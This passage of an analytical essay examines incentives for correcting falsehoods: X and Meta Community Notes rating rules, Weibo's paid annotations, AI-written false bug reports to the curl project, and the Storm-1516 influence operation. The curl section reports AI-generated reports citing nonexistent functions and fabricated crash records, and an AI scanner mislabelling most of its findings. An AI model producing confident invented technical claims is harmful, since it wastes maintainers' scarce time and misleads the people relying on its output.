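Suppose that 900 raters sit at +1 on the scale of viewpoints and 100 sit at −1, that all are equally generous, and that μ is 0.25. An accurate note corrects a claim popular with the smaller camp, and 90 per cent of the larger camp but only 20 per cent of the smaller one rate it helpful. The average of the two camps is 0.55, so i_n = 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, and the note stays hidden although 83 per cent of all raters found it helpful. Another note warns about a fake investment advert, and 70 per cent of each camp rate it helpful. Its i_n is 0.45, so X shows it. The real software also pulls its estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a new note needs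 stronger support.

This rule prevents a large group from attaching a false note to an opponent's post by numbers alone, but it also lets a camp block any correction it dislikes. Mündges calls this a veto and says that accurate notes on very popular posts regularly fail even after thousands of votes. He coordinates the European fact-checkers' network, whose members could lose funding from Meta, but academic work on the selection rule has also found that it disadvantages polarising content. Agreement between camps also doesn't guarantee that a note is true, since both may share a mistake.

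Only about 10 per cent of the notes written on X appear in public, according to Mündges, and Meta said in 2025 that it had published 6 per cent of those written on its own platforms (Engadget, *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*). The notes that do appear are often late. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, put the average delay on X at 14 days, while a popular post usually gets most of its views in the first few hours. A few notes that take months may raise that average, but even a one-day delay would miss most of the audience.

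Volunteers have little reason to keep writing notes if few of them appear. If writing a note takes effort worth 50 cents to the writer and one note in ten appears, the writer has to value seeing it in public at more than $5 for the effort to make sense. A few enthusiasts therefore write most of the notes. The top 10 per cent of contributors on X wrote 58 per cent of the notes in one study, and eight automated accounts wrote half of the notes visible there in the first three weeks of May 2026.

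### How much the volunteers cover

After a year and a half, Meta had 1.4 million contributors in the United States and had published more than 50,000 notes. Mündges compares this with the 49 million European labels, which makes the notes look negligible. Meta told Indicator that on a given day it now labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the old American programme. The figures in both comparisons are accurate, as far as anyone outside Meta can tell, but they probably don't count the same thing. Fifty thousand notes is roughly 100 a day, whereas the European programme labelled about 135,000 items a day. Unless the American programme was tiny by comparison, Meta must be leaving out the copies that its software labelled. Each note applies to a single post, so a duplicate needs a new note, which must also be written and rated.

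Community Notes also cover different falsehoods from those that professional fact-checkers debunk. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram had one, compared with 20.5 per cent on X. Instagram posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is younger than X's and needs time. The test measures whether volunteers cover the falsehoods AFP chose to debunk, so it can't show that their other notes are worthless. Mantzarlis also helped to set up Meta's fact-checking programme. But leaving a false vaccine claim uncorrected can do real damage.

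Meta says more than 200 million Americans saw at least one of the notes that do appear in July 2026. Readers may see only the first words, because the text is small and partly hidden behind a "more" link. Meta's notes also don't reduce the reach of the posts they correct, whereas "False" ratings did. It is unclear whether this difference matters, because the AFP study didn't establish how much of the 8 per cent came from the label and how much from the loss of reach. People outside the United States don't see the American notes, and Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from labelling posts by foreign publishers. A false story from an American publisher can therefore go uncorrected in every other country.

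### Weibo pays by the note

Weibo's version, Weibo Annotations, lets users attach corrections or missing context to other people's posts. Weibo reviews each note and decides whether to display it, so contributors don't need agreement from people with opposing views. In May 2025, Weibo said more than 12 million accounts could write notes but it received only about 200 a day.

On 7 May 2025 Weibo started paying contributors for notes that correct misleading posts. A note that passes review earns between 5 and 50 yuan, roughly $0.70 to $7, depending on how misleading the post was, how far it had spread, and how quickly and usefully the note corrected it. Only the first approved note on a post earns anything, and each account can be paid for at most three notes a day. If the author of the false post takes part in Weibo's advertising scheme, and Weibo judges that the post did harm, the contributor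 can also receive all the advertising revenue the post had earned.

The advertising rule works a little like a short sale, because the person who spread the falsehood pays the person who exposed it. It also gives contributors a reason to wait. Suppose a false post earns 10 yuan a day and there is a one-in-five chance each day that someone else will correct it first. Leaving the basic fee aside, a contributor who has spotted the post does better on average by waiting until it has earned 40 yuan. The basic fee rewards speed, which weakens the incentive to wait.

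For *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), Lin, Xie and colleagues collected public posts linked to Weibo Annotations from August 2023 to July 2026. They identified 42,853 genuine notes by 9,917 accounts and interviewed 15 contributors. They used an AI model, which they checked against human scores, to rate each note from 1 to 5 on qualities such as evidence and objectivity.

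To estimate the effect of the payments, the researchers fitted a statistical model to data from the 90 days before the scheme began. They used it to project the next 90 days, continuing the earlier trend and allowing for differences between days of the week, and compared the projection with what happened.

| Daily average | Before | After | Projected without payments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
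| Notes written | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +139.5% |
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +70.9% |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | none |
| Notes displayed | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −16.5% |
| Engagement score per note | 1.73 | 1.28 | 2.73 | −1.46 |

The payments brought in many more notes without lowering their average quality score, a success given that paying by the piece often encourages careless work. Some users still complained of copied or low-effort notes. The increase in notes was strongest soon after the launch and weakened later in the 90 days.

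The number of notes displayed was 16.5 per cent below the projection, but the model's 90 per cent interval ran from 38.0 per cent below it to 18.6 per cent above, so the payments may have had no effect on display or even a modest positive one. The average number of likes, comments and reposts per note was clearly lower than projected.

### How far to trust the Weibo estimates

These results depend heavily on the projection, which assumes that, without payments, the number of notes displayed each day would have almost tripled within a few months, from 2.3 to 6.6. Growth that fast seldom lasts. In the raw figures, notes displayed more than doubled after the scheme began, and the shortfall appears only because the projection grew even faster. The engagement result is a bit more reliable, since the score also fell in the raw figures. The score is a logarithm. Converted back, it fell from roughly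 4.6 reactions per note to 2.6, while the projection was about 14. The results therefore support the claim that engagement per note fell, but not that it fell by as much as the gap between the actual and projected figures implies.

The sample also missed most notes. Weibo reported about 200 a day before the scheme, but Lin and colleagues found only 17 a day because they searched for a particular hashtag and similar markers. If the payments also led people to use the hashtag more often, part of the measured rise in output came from notes becoming easier to find. The study covers one platform and one policy, with no similar platform for comparison, so its estimates would also include the effects of anything else Weibo changed that spring. The researchers did rerun the analysis with false starting dates, and the rises in output and contributors and the fall in engagement at the true date still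 stood out.

They also measured display only once, when they collected the data. At that point, 7.9 per cent of the notes were visible on their posts, 54.5 per cent were not visible although the post was still online, and 34.7 per cent belonged to posts that were no longer accessible. The researchers could not count this last group as displayed, but some of the posts may have disappeared because of the correction, as happened on Facebook. If so, the researchers counted some of the most successful notes as having no reach.

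These doubts do not easily explain the difference between how many notes were written and how many were shown. About 14 per cent of the daily notes in the sample became visible on their posts before the scheme, and about 7 per cent did afterwards.

### Why the money did not buy reach

A short seller loses money on a report that nobody reads, so short sellers work hard to get attention. A Weibo contributor gets the fee once the note passes review. The fee depends partly on how far the false post had spread, but not on how many people see the correction. Contributors therefore have a reason to write more notes but much less reason to make sure people read them.

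Contributors had little influence over the review or display of notes, which Weibo controlled both before and after the payment scheme began. They told the researchers that some notes passed within minutes while others waited far longer, and one compared submitting a note to buying a lottery ticket. They rarely learned why a note had failed, though one man with access to customer support got an explanation and chose his targets differently afterwards. Some users suspected bias against particular accounts or topics, which the study could neither confirm nor rule out. When a company under Chinese censorship reviews the notes, payments can encourage only the corrections that the company is willing to approve.

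The rule that only the first approved note gets paid also wastes effort. If five people race to correct the same popular post, the sample gains five notes but only one earns money. The race favours quick work over careful work, and so does the fee, which doesn't rise with the difficulty of the checking. Suppose a contributor expects 20 yuan for an approved note and values an hour at 30 yuan. A ten-minute note takes 5 yuan of their time, so it is worth writing if its chance of being the first approved is above one in four. An hour-long note takes 30 yuan of their time and isn't worth writing even if approval is certain, so the scheme leaves such notes to people who would write them without pay. One contributor estimated that a note took at least three to five times as long as an ordinary post, and conflicting official sources made it harder still.

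Even after a note is displayed, readers still have to notice it. More than half of the notes (52.3 per cent) received no likes, comments or reposts, and a note's quality had almost no correlation with how many it received (0.068, where 1 would mean that better notes always got more). One contributor relied on an existing fan community for the early likes that helped a note to spread, an advantage that contributors without fans lacked even when they had good evidence.

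Lin and colleagues suggest that platforms should give every approved note some initial exposure alongside the original post, and tell contributors how many people saw it. Paying contributors by the number of readers would be more direct, but it would also encourage them to target posts that were already causing fights. Under Meta's old system, software attached each fact-check to copies of the same claim, so fact-checkers didn't need to promote it. Only the platform can cheaply put corrections in front of many readers, and none of these schemes pays it to do so.

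### Harassment of the people who correct

A correction that reaches people can make its author a target. One Weibo contributor described strangers who first asked politely for a note to be taken down and then turned abusive, and said "I was cursed at in thousands of comments". Among notes with at least two comments, toxic comments made up an average of 9.0 per cent of comments on notes with almost no engagement and 62.9 per cent on the most popular ones. Popular notes probably deal with angrier disputes, and some of the abuse may have been meant for the original poster. The payments did not clearly make the comments more hostile.

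In the profit test, this means that r rises with a correction's success. An eBay buyer who feared retaliation had to worry about one seller, but a Weibo contributor has to worry about everyone who liked the false post. The further the post spreads, the more worthwhile it is to correct and the more of these people there are. Suppose a note that nobody notices brings its author no abuse, while one that a million people read brings abuse the author would pay 200 yuan to avoid. With the fee capped at 50 yuan, an author who expects no advertising money and cares only about profit would choose to correct posts that hardly anyone will see.

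People also use corrections to harass others. Weibo users described opponents who repeatedly attached notes to the same person's posts, and one contributor saw several accounts post nearly identical comments calling on the platform to punish someone. Weibo lets people appeal against notes and can suspend accounts that abuse the feature. The researchers had difficulty recruiting anyone who had used notes this way, so they know less about the attackers than about their targets.

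X lowers the risk of retaliation by having contributors write under aliases, but this makes it hard for them to build a public reputation, one of the few rewards an unpaid volunteer might hope for. Professional fact-checkers work under their own names. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 65 per cent of organisations reported harassment or threats in 2025, down from 78 per cent the year before, while the share facing lawsuits rose from 16.4 to 20.4 per cent. The network runs a legal defence fund that spreads some of the cost of lawsuits among its members, while Weibo contributors mostly face retaliation on their own.

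## False AI-written bug reports sent to the curl project

Weibo's fees at least brought in more genuine corrections. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, also paid outsiders for reports of real security flaws. From late 2024, a growing share of the reports they received were false, and AI wrote many of the false ones.

Daniel Stenberg founded the curl project almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. He estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Because the program is open source, anyone can read its code and find vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. Reporting one protects billions of devices but normally earns nothing, so in April 2019 the project began offering a bounty for each proven vulnerability through HackerOne, a platform that hosts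 such schemes. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, the scheme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by January 2026, or about $1,150 each.

### Flaws that did not exist

The curl team always rejected most reports. In the scheme's better years, a little over 15 per cent described a real vulnerability, and the rest were mistakes or ordinary bugs. In 2025 that share fell below 5 per cent.

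Some of the false reports were entirely made up. In his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes one that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened and included a fabricated record of the crash. Such reports were polite, confident and full of technical detail, so a maintainer had to look closely to reject them. In May 2025 Stenberg announced instant bans for anyone who sent one. "We are effectively being DDoSed", he wrote in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, comparing the reports to an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic. At that point the project had not received any valid reports produced with AI help.

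In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20 per cent of that year's reports were "AI slop", which is too few to explain the whole drop in the share of genuine reports. If those reports had been worthless and the others as good as before, about 12 per cent of all reports would still have been genuine, so the others got worse too. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled their senders in less obvious ways, and that earlier researchers might already have found the easy flaws.

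He also thought that many senders believed they were helping. Such a report is not a deceptive signal, because nobody made it false on purpose, but the maintainers have to do as much work to reject it as they would for a deliberate fake. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation for bad reports, and the project banned offenders, but a newcomer could open another account.

### Ten cents to write, hours to check

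Suppose the bounty is $500 and a false report has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the team. Each report then brings in $5 on average. If a convincing report takes $20 worth of effort to write, the sender can expect to lose $15. If an AI model writes it for $0.10, the sender can expect to gain $4.90, and can repeat this a thousand times.

Checking reports did not get easier in the same way. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each. If three and a half people each spend an hour on a report, at $50 an hour, their time is worth $175. A thousand false reports would then cost the sender $100, earn about $5,000 in bounties and take $175,000 worth of the maintainers' time. Stenberg's colleagues did not work on curl full time, and he pointed out that some might have only three hours a week for it, so one false report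 could use up all the time a volunteer had for curl that week.

Ten cents is a realistic price for an AI-generated finding. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, so each finding would cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check. The company has an interest in making manual checking look hopeless, but even at three minutes per finding, checking would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

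Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, build a cost model around this gap. They separate the cost of generating reports from the cost of validating them, and divide the total by the number of genuine vulnerabilities instead of the number of reports. For checking alone, the hours spent per genuine vulnerability are

h / π

where h is the time needed to check one report and π is the share of reports that are genuine. The table applies this to curl's figures with h at 3.5 hours, a guess from within Stenberg's range.

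| Period | Reports | Share confirmed | Hours of checking per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 a week | about 15 per cent | 23 |
| 2025 | 2 to 4 a week | below 5 per cent | more than 70 |
| April 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15 to 16 per cent | about 23 |

In the profit test, the curl maintainers are the correctors. Each false report raises c without adding to what they gain, but they have to keep reading reports because the next one may describe a real bug.

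### After the bounty

The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 31 January 2026, to remove the incentive for what Stenberg called "made up lies". It also moved its reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but found the tools there inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without rewards. Reports fell sharply in the meantime but later picked up again. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered, although almost every report now showed signs of AI use.

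Some of this follows from the arithmetic, since without a reward a false report only loses its sender ten cents. But AI models were improving during the same months, and people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same surge of good reports. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 public bug reports to 101 popular open-source projects chosen without regard to bounties, and found signs of AI involvement in 3,000 of the reports. Among those that maintainers had ruled on, the valid share rose by almost 5 percentage points per quarter. Better models therefore probably explain much of the improvement at curl too.

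Paying bounties does not always bring a surge in reports. The Ruby, Node and Rails projects also paid bounties, but according to HackerOne's figures, their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose steeply. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of curl's problem but could not explain why curl was affected more than the other projects.

Google's experience supports his suspicion. Its reward programmes paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues. In March 2026 it warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about invented bugs and others about trivial ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). In October it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme because invalid AI submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic,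 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). By then curl had seen almost no slop for months. If better models alone had ended curl's false reports, they should have ended Google's too. The comparison is rough, because Google may call a report invalid where curl would record an ordinary bug.

Stenberg's team dropped the reward but kept the queue open, so an honest researcher could still report a flaw without being paid for it. Google closed its queue, which kept out true reports as well as false ones.

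### When the reports are true

One day in May 2026, curl received 18 reports, as many as in two months of 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. The maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Paying customers still got support during the break, and Stenberg had thought worried companies might sign up. By his account, none did, and he concluded that commercial users were not worried. Free riding would also explain this, because every company that uses curl gets its fixes, whether or not it pays.

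Reports surged again in the autumn. The release of 14 October fixed 24 vulnerabilities. One, found by the AI company Anthropic, was rated high severity, which Stenberg's team rarely does. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *A curl audit by Aisle* that engineers at the security firm Aisle, using AI tools, had found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person. Later that month, about ten reports a day arrived for several days. At 3.5 hours each, checking them would have needed more than four people working full time. That may be too low, since Stenberg's slides give a range of hours to days per report, with better reports taking longer. A crude fake can be rejected as soon as someone looks for the function it cites and finds it missing, but a plausible claim has to be understood first.

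In November Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a free scanning service that the maintainers had joined. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- 3 were not bugs;
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real fault, but Anthropic had labelled only five correctly. Eleven of the faults were still unfixed on 18 November. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, and the team postponed work on them until after its next release.

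The maintainers cannot throw such reports away. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would leave users exposed, and he notes that some of the team also sell support contracts that promise a secure program. The maintainers can, however, share the work. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Over 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below high severity. Attackers can read the public reports too, but Stenberg accepts this in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) because the flaws are minor. He expects each report to take as much work as before and hopes that more people will do it. By late November a record number of people, more than 200, had contributed code that year, many of them with AI help.

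Other projects also have a growing backlog. In Liu and colleagues' data, maintainers had reached no verdict on 62 per cent of the reports of bugs that AI had found. Some of those reports were only weeks old when data collection ended, so the share should fall if maintainers catch up.

### Whom a deposit would shut out

Stenberg wrote in May 2025 that he would charge people for wasting the team's time if he could. A gentler version is a deposit, which the reporter gets back unless the team rejects the report. The table shows the average result for a sender who spends $0.10 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and for an honest reporter with an 80 per cent chance. It does not count the honest reporter's work.

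| Rule | False report | Honest report |
|---|---|---|
| $500 bounty | +$4.90 | +$400 |
| $500 bounty and $10 deposit | −$5.00 | +$398 |
| No bounty | −$0.10 | $0 |
| No bounty and $10 deposit | −$10.00 | −$2 |

Requiring a deposit looks much better than abolishing the bounty. A deposit turns the liar's profit into a loss and costs the honest reporter $2 on average, whereas abolishing the bounty costs the honest reporter $400. The deposit has to rise as false reports become more convincing. If better models raised the chance of fooling the team to 5 per cent, the deposit would have to exceed $26 and would cost the honest reporter more than $5 on average. If there were no bounty, a deposit would make people who report flaws as a favour pay to do so.

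Averages also don't show that some people can't pay the deposit at all. Ten dollars is a day's pay in some countries, and a teenager who has found a real flaw may not have a bank card. Someone who has noticed something odd but can't prove it is dangerous might expect a 20 per cent chance of success, and so an average loss of $8, yet the project would want to hear about some of those cases. A person who sincerely believes in a flaw that a chatbot made up would pay the $10 and expect it back. A deposit therefore works best against people who know they are probably wrong, and Stenberg thought many of his worst reporters didn't realise they were wrong.

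Stenberg ended the bounty instead of charging a fee to submit reports. He said that international payments and disputed charges would create work for an already overloaded team, and that a fee would keep away some people with legitimate findings. He left open the possibility of charging later.

A deposit would also make it matter more where the maintainers draw the line between accepting and rejecting a report. If Anthropic had staked $10 on each of its 45 findings, it would have lost $400 by forfeiting the deposit on everything that was not a vulnerability, but only $40 by forfeiting it where there was no real fault. During 2026 the maintainers raised the standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability. If they kept the forfeited money, reporters would suspect them of rejecting too much, a worry that also applies to deposits behind public claims.

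Asking for proof costs an honest reporter no money. In Liu and colleagues' study, the odds of a report being valid were more than twice as high when AI had helped reproduce the fault, but AI help with the writing made no significant difference. Maintainers can run a reproducer, a short program that triggers the fault, far faster than they can read hundreds of lines of explanation. But AI now writes reproducers too, and the maintainers in the study rejected 23.5 per cent of the AI-generated ones, compared with 5.1 per cent of the rest. Even a working reproducer shows only that the fault exists. Anthropic's 45 findings came with reproducers, but the maintainers still had to work out which faults could hurt anybody.

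## Storm-1516 and AI-scaled influence operations

Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, released about one false story a week between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Its stories have no market price, so nobody can profit by selling them short. Made-up stories about a politician's private life also lack the kind of test and bounty that the curl maintainers had, who could check a reported flaw by running the code and for almost seven years paid people who found real ones.

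An election contract is the closest thing to a bet against such a story. Suppose a fake video lowers the price of a candidate's contract from 40 cents to 37. Someone who knows the video is fake can buy the contract, but it pays out if the candidate wins, whether or not anyone exposes the video. If enough voters believe the video, 37 cents is the right price, and the buyer can expect no profit from knowing it is fake.

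### How a fabricated story travels

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who run the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina, identified the campaign in December 2023, and Microsoft later gave it its name. Its method is narrative laundering, which resembles money laundering because each step hides where something came from. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, divide it into three stages:

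1. **Placement.** The operators invent a story and post it somewhere obscure, such as a new account or a website that imitates a news outlet.
2. **Layering.** Better-known accounts and outlets repeat it. Storm-1516 uses Russian state media and compliant foreign outlets, but relies mostly on influencers, whom it pays much as a shoe company would.
3. **Integration.** Ordinary people who find the story believable pass it on without knowing its source.

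By the third stage, most of the people spreading the story are sincere, and removing the original account does not remove their posts. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found no widespread use of automated accounts. A platform that looks only for fake accounts would therefore miss much of the traffic.

The KGB used similar methods. Its story that American scientists had created AIDS appeared in an Indian newspaper in 1983 and took years to spread widely. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, concluded that the new campaign distributed falsehoods faster, in greater volume and more cheaply than its Soviet predecessors. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), more than 40 per cent of the network's stories target Ukraine and another third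 concern elections in other countries.

Western governments have linked the operation to Russian military intelligence. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), from the activist news site YAC News, cites a US Treasury finding that the agency paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news websites. Britain later sanctioned the same think tank for coordinating support for Storm-1516. The Russian embassy in Washington has previously denied interfering in American elections.

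### The midterm elections of November 2026

In the two weeks before the vote on 3 November, Storm-1516 spread false claims that three Democratic Senate candidates had committed abuse or violence: James Talarico in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) followed one such story through its first two days. On 20 October an account with few followers, created the month before, posted two videos on X accusing a Democratic candidate. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings, all of which had spread earlier Storm-1516 stories, posted one of the videos themselves. Other accounts then pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according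 to Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. By late the next day X had suspended the first account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

X acted quickly compared with its volunteer notes, which take far longer on average, but the video had already reached a large audience. A view may mean only that someone scrolled past the video, so the count overstates how many people watched it.

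The videos about Brown and Jackson took less work to make. The operators dubbed synthetic voices over real local news broadcasts. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that X removed the first posts of the Brown and Talarico videos, but copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

Nobody has shown that the videos changed any votes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told reporters he had seen no sign that any foreign country could interfere with the voting itself. Linvill doubts that persuasion is the aim. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, adding that an operation can still reinforce what people already believe. The campaign continued after the election, and in early December Linvill said it had released new stories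 the week before.

### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

The Clemson paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, provides the best measurement of the campaign's effects. It covers 11 stories released between July 2023 and December 2024, which claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti sports car and other luxuries. The stories implied that the couple had spent Western aid on themselves.

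The luxuries made the stories easy to track. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier in connection with the Zelenskyys before the campaign claimed that Zelenska had bought a fortune in jewellery there, and hardly anyone could discuss the claim without using the word. For each story, the researchers measured three things every week:

- the share of X posts about the couple that contained the story's keywords;
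- the share of X posts about them that alleged or implied corruption of any kind, which an AI model judged from a random sample of 40,000 posts;
- Google's search-interest score for the story as a share of its score for Zelenskyy.

They then estimated, for each outcome,

share for story i in week j = a_i + B_j

where a_i is the story's average over the four weeks before its release and B_j is the average rise across all 11 stories in week j. The table gives the estimates in percentage points.

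| | Before release | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| X posts alleging corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Google searches about the story | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

X carried about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.6 per cent of an average week's posts would be some 40,000. The keyword share rose for all 11 stories, but it includes posts that mocked or disputed them, so the corruption share matters more. That share rose from about 10 per cent to 17. It would have stayed flat if the stories had only displaced other accusations, or if most of the talk had been refutation.

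The effect on corruption talk was gone a week later, and the campaign kept people on the subject by releasing another story. An increase of 6.8 points in 11 of the study's 78 weeks raises the average by about one point, or roughly a tenth of its usual level.

Warren and colleagues suggest that if the campaign's other stories were as effective, it influenced 7 to 10 per cent of the conversation on its targeted topics throughout the period. That seems too high, because the campaign released about one story a week but spread them across many topics. Only 21 of the 65 stories concerned the Zelenskyys, about one every four weeks. If all 21 had the measured effect, they would account for 2 to 3 per cent of the conversation about the couple over the whole period.

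The corruption measure also appears to undercount. In a check of 299 posts, human reviewers agreed with 87 per cent of the AI model's corruption labels, but the model caught only 58 per cent of the posts they identified as alleging corruption. Taken at face value, these rates put the true share before a release closer to 15 per cent than 10. The error would distort the rise only if the model were unusually good or bad at recognising the campaign's kind of accusation.

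A bigger worry is that the operators choose when to release the stories, while the method assumes that nothing else increased talk of corruption in the weeks they appeared. If the operators waited for a scandal or a debate over aid to Ukraine, some of the increase would have happened anyway. Timing can't explain the keyword results, because no ordinary news event makes people write about Zelenskyy and Cartier. Bots could also have inflated the figures, but the results were similar or larger without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, and Google searches rose too.

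### Attention and belief

Earlier studies had found no effect on what people think. Christopher Bail and colleagues studied Americans who had interacted on Twitter in late 2017 with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory", and detected no change in their political attitudes. Gregory Eady and colleagues found no relationship between exposure to the agency's posts in 2016 and changes in attitudes or voting. In their data, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of those users were already strong Republicans.

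Warren and colleagues accept these findings but argue that they address only a narrow question. Both studies compare people who saw the original posts with similar people who didn't. When a story succeeds, people in the second group hear it too, from friends or politicians who repeat it, so the comparison can miss most of the effect.

They also argue that an operation can succeed without changing anyone's mind. Research on Twitter has found that American legislators follow their supporters' concerns more than they lead them. A legislator who sees corruption in Ukraine discussed everywhere may conclude that voters care about it and vote accordingly. When the yacht story appeared, the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to it and called aid to Ukraine a corrupt scheme.

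The paper measured the first step in this argument, but it has no data on what legislators inferred from X or how they voted. Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024, several months after the yacht story, so talk of corruption did not settle that vote, though it may have helped delay it. Support for Ukraine has fallen among Republican voters but not among Democrats. However, Republican leaders were also turning against the aid, and they reach far more voters than Storm-1516 does. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill says that any marketing company would celebrate an 8 per cent share of a conversation, but that share doesn't show whether the campaign changed opinions or votes.

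Other researchers think that the fear of foreign propaganda does more damage than the propaganda. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) argues that the troubles people blame on foreign interference probably have domestic causes, and that exaggerating the threat can erode the public trust that warnings are supposed to protect. The Clemson results are compatible with much of this. About 10 per cent of posts about Zelenskyy already alleged corruption before each story appeared, and some later spikes in such posts were unrelated to Storm-1516.

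If the aim is attention, however, corrections are harder to time. Most of the discussion of the Zelenskyy stories was over within a week. A fact-check in the second week may still help the historical record, but by then the false story has already drawn the attention its makers wanted.

### When a correction spreads the story

A refutation has to mention the accusation. If the goal is to get people talking, a newspaper that explains why Zelenska did not buy a Bugatti helps by repeating the claim, possibly to readers who had never heard it.

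The evidence on beliefs is mostly reassuring. *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments with 1,718 participants. Some people read corrections of false claims they had never met before, and a week later they were no more likely to hold the misconception than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. The Clemson data also suggest that refutations did little to drive discussion on X. Fact-checkers examined nearly all of the 11 stories, often quickly, yet posts refuting the accusations made up less than 0.4 per cent of posts about the couple, and posts supporting the accusations were more than 27 times as common. The count of refuting posts is probably too low, because the AI model could not see links or images and the count left out notes attached to other people's posts.

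Small effects can still matter when the correction reaches far more people than the lie did. Suppose 100,000 people have seen a fake video and 30 per cent of them believe it. A newspaper with 2 million readers, 5,000 of whom saw the video, refutes it and convinces all 1,500 believers among them that it is fake. It also tells 1,995,000 people about the accusation for the first time. If more than 0.075 per cent of them then suspect it might be true, the newspaper has created more believers than it removed. No experiment with 1,718 participants could detect an effect that small.

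The danger shrinks as the story spreads, because once most of the newspaper's readers have seen the video, few will first learn of it from the refutation. It also shrinks when a platform attaches the correction to the false post, because only people who see the post see the correction.

City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) reports that a sister operation, Operation Overload, appears to publish some fakes simply to use up fact-checkers' time. Joseph Bodnar, a researcher who studied the operation, told City Desk that one success in 100 videos would be a win. Fact-checkers face the same problem as the curl team, because they don't know in advance which fake will spread.

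### Who would gain by exposing a story

People defamed by a story have the strongest motive to correct it and can usually disprove it most easily. Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's whose name and photograph appeared in one video, knew at once that the allegation attributed to her was false and told the Associated Press it was "completely made up". The television station whose broadcast the operators had imitated for the Jackson video needed only to confirm that it had never aired the clip. For both, c was close to zero. But neither could make people who had seen the videos read the denials, so q was low. A candidate's denial also persuades few opponents, since a guilty candidate would deny the story too.

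A defamation suit could let the injured person collect part of G, but the operators are in Russia, where courts can't easily reach them. The influencers are better targets because at least one of them is in the United States. He told CNN in 2024 that a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. To win, an American politician would have to prove that the influencer knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was, and the case would probably end years after the election.

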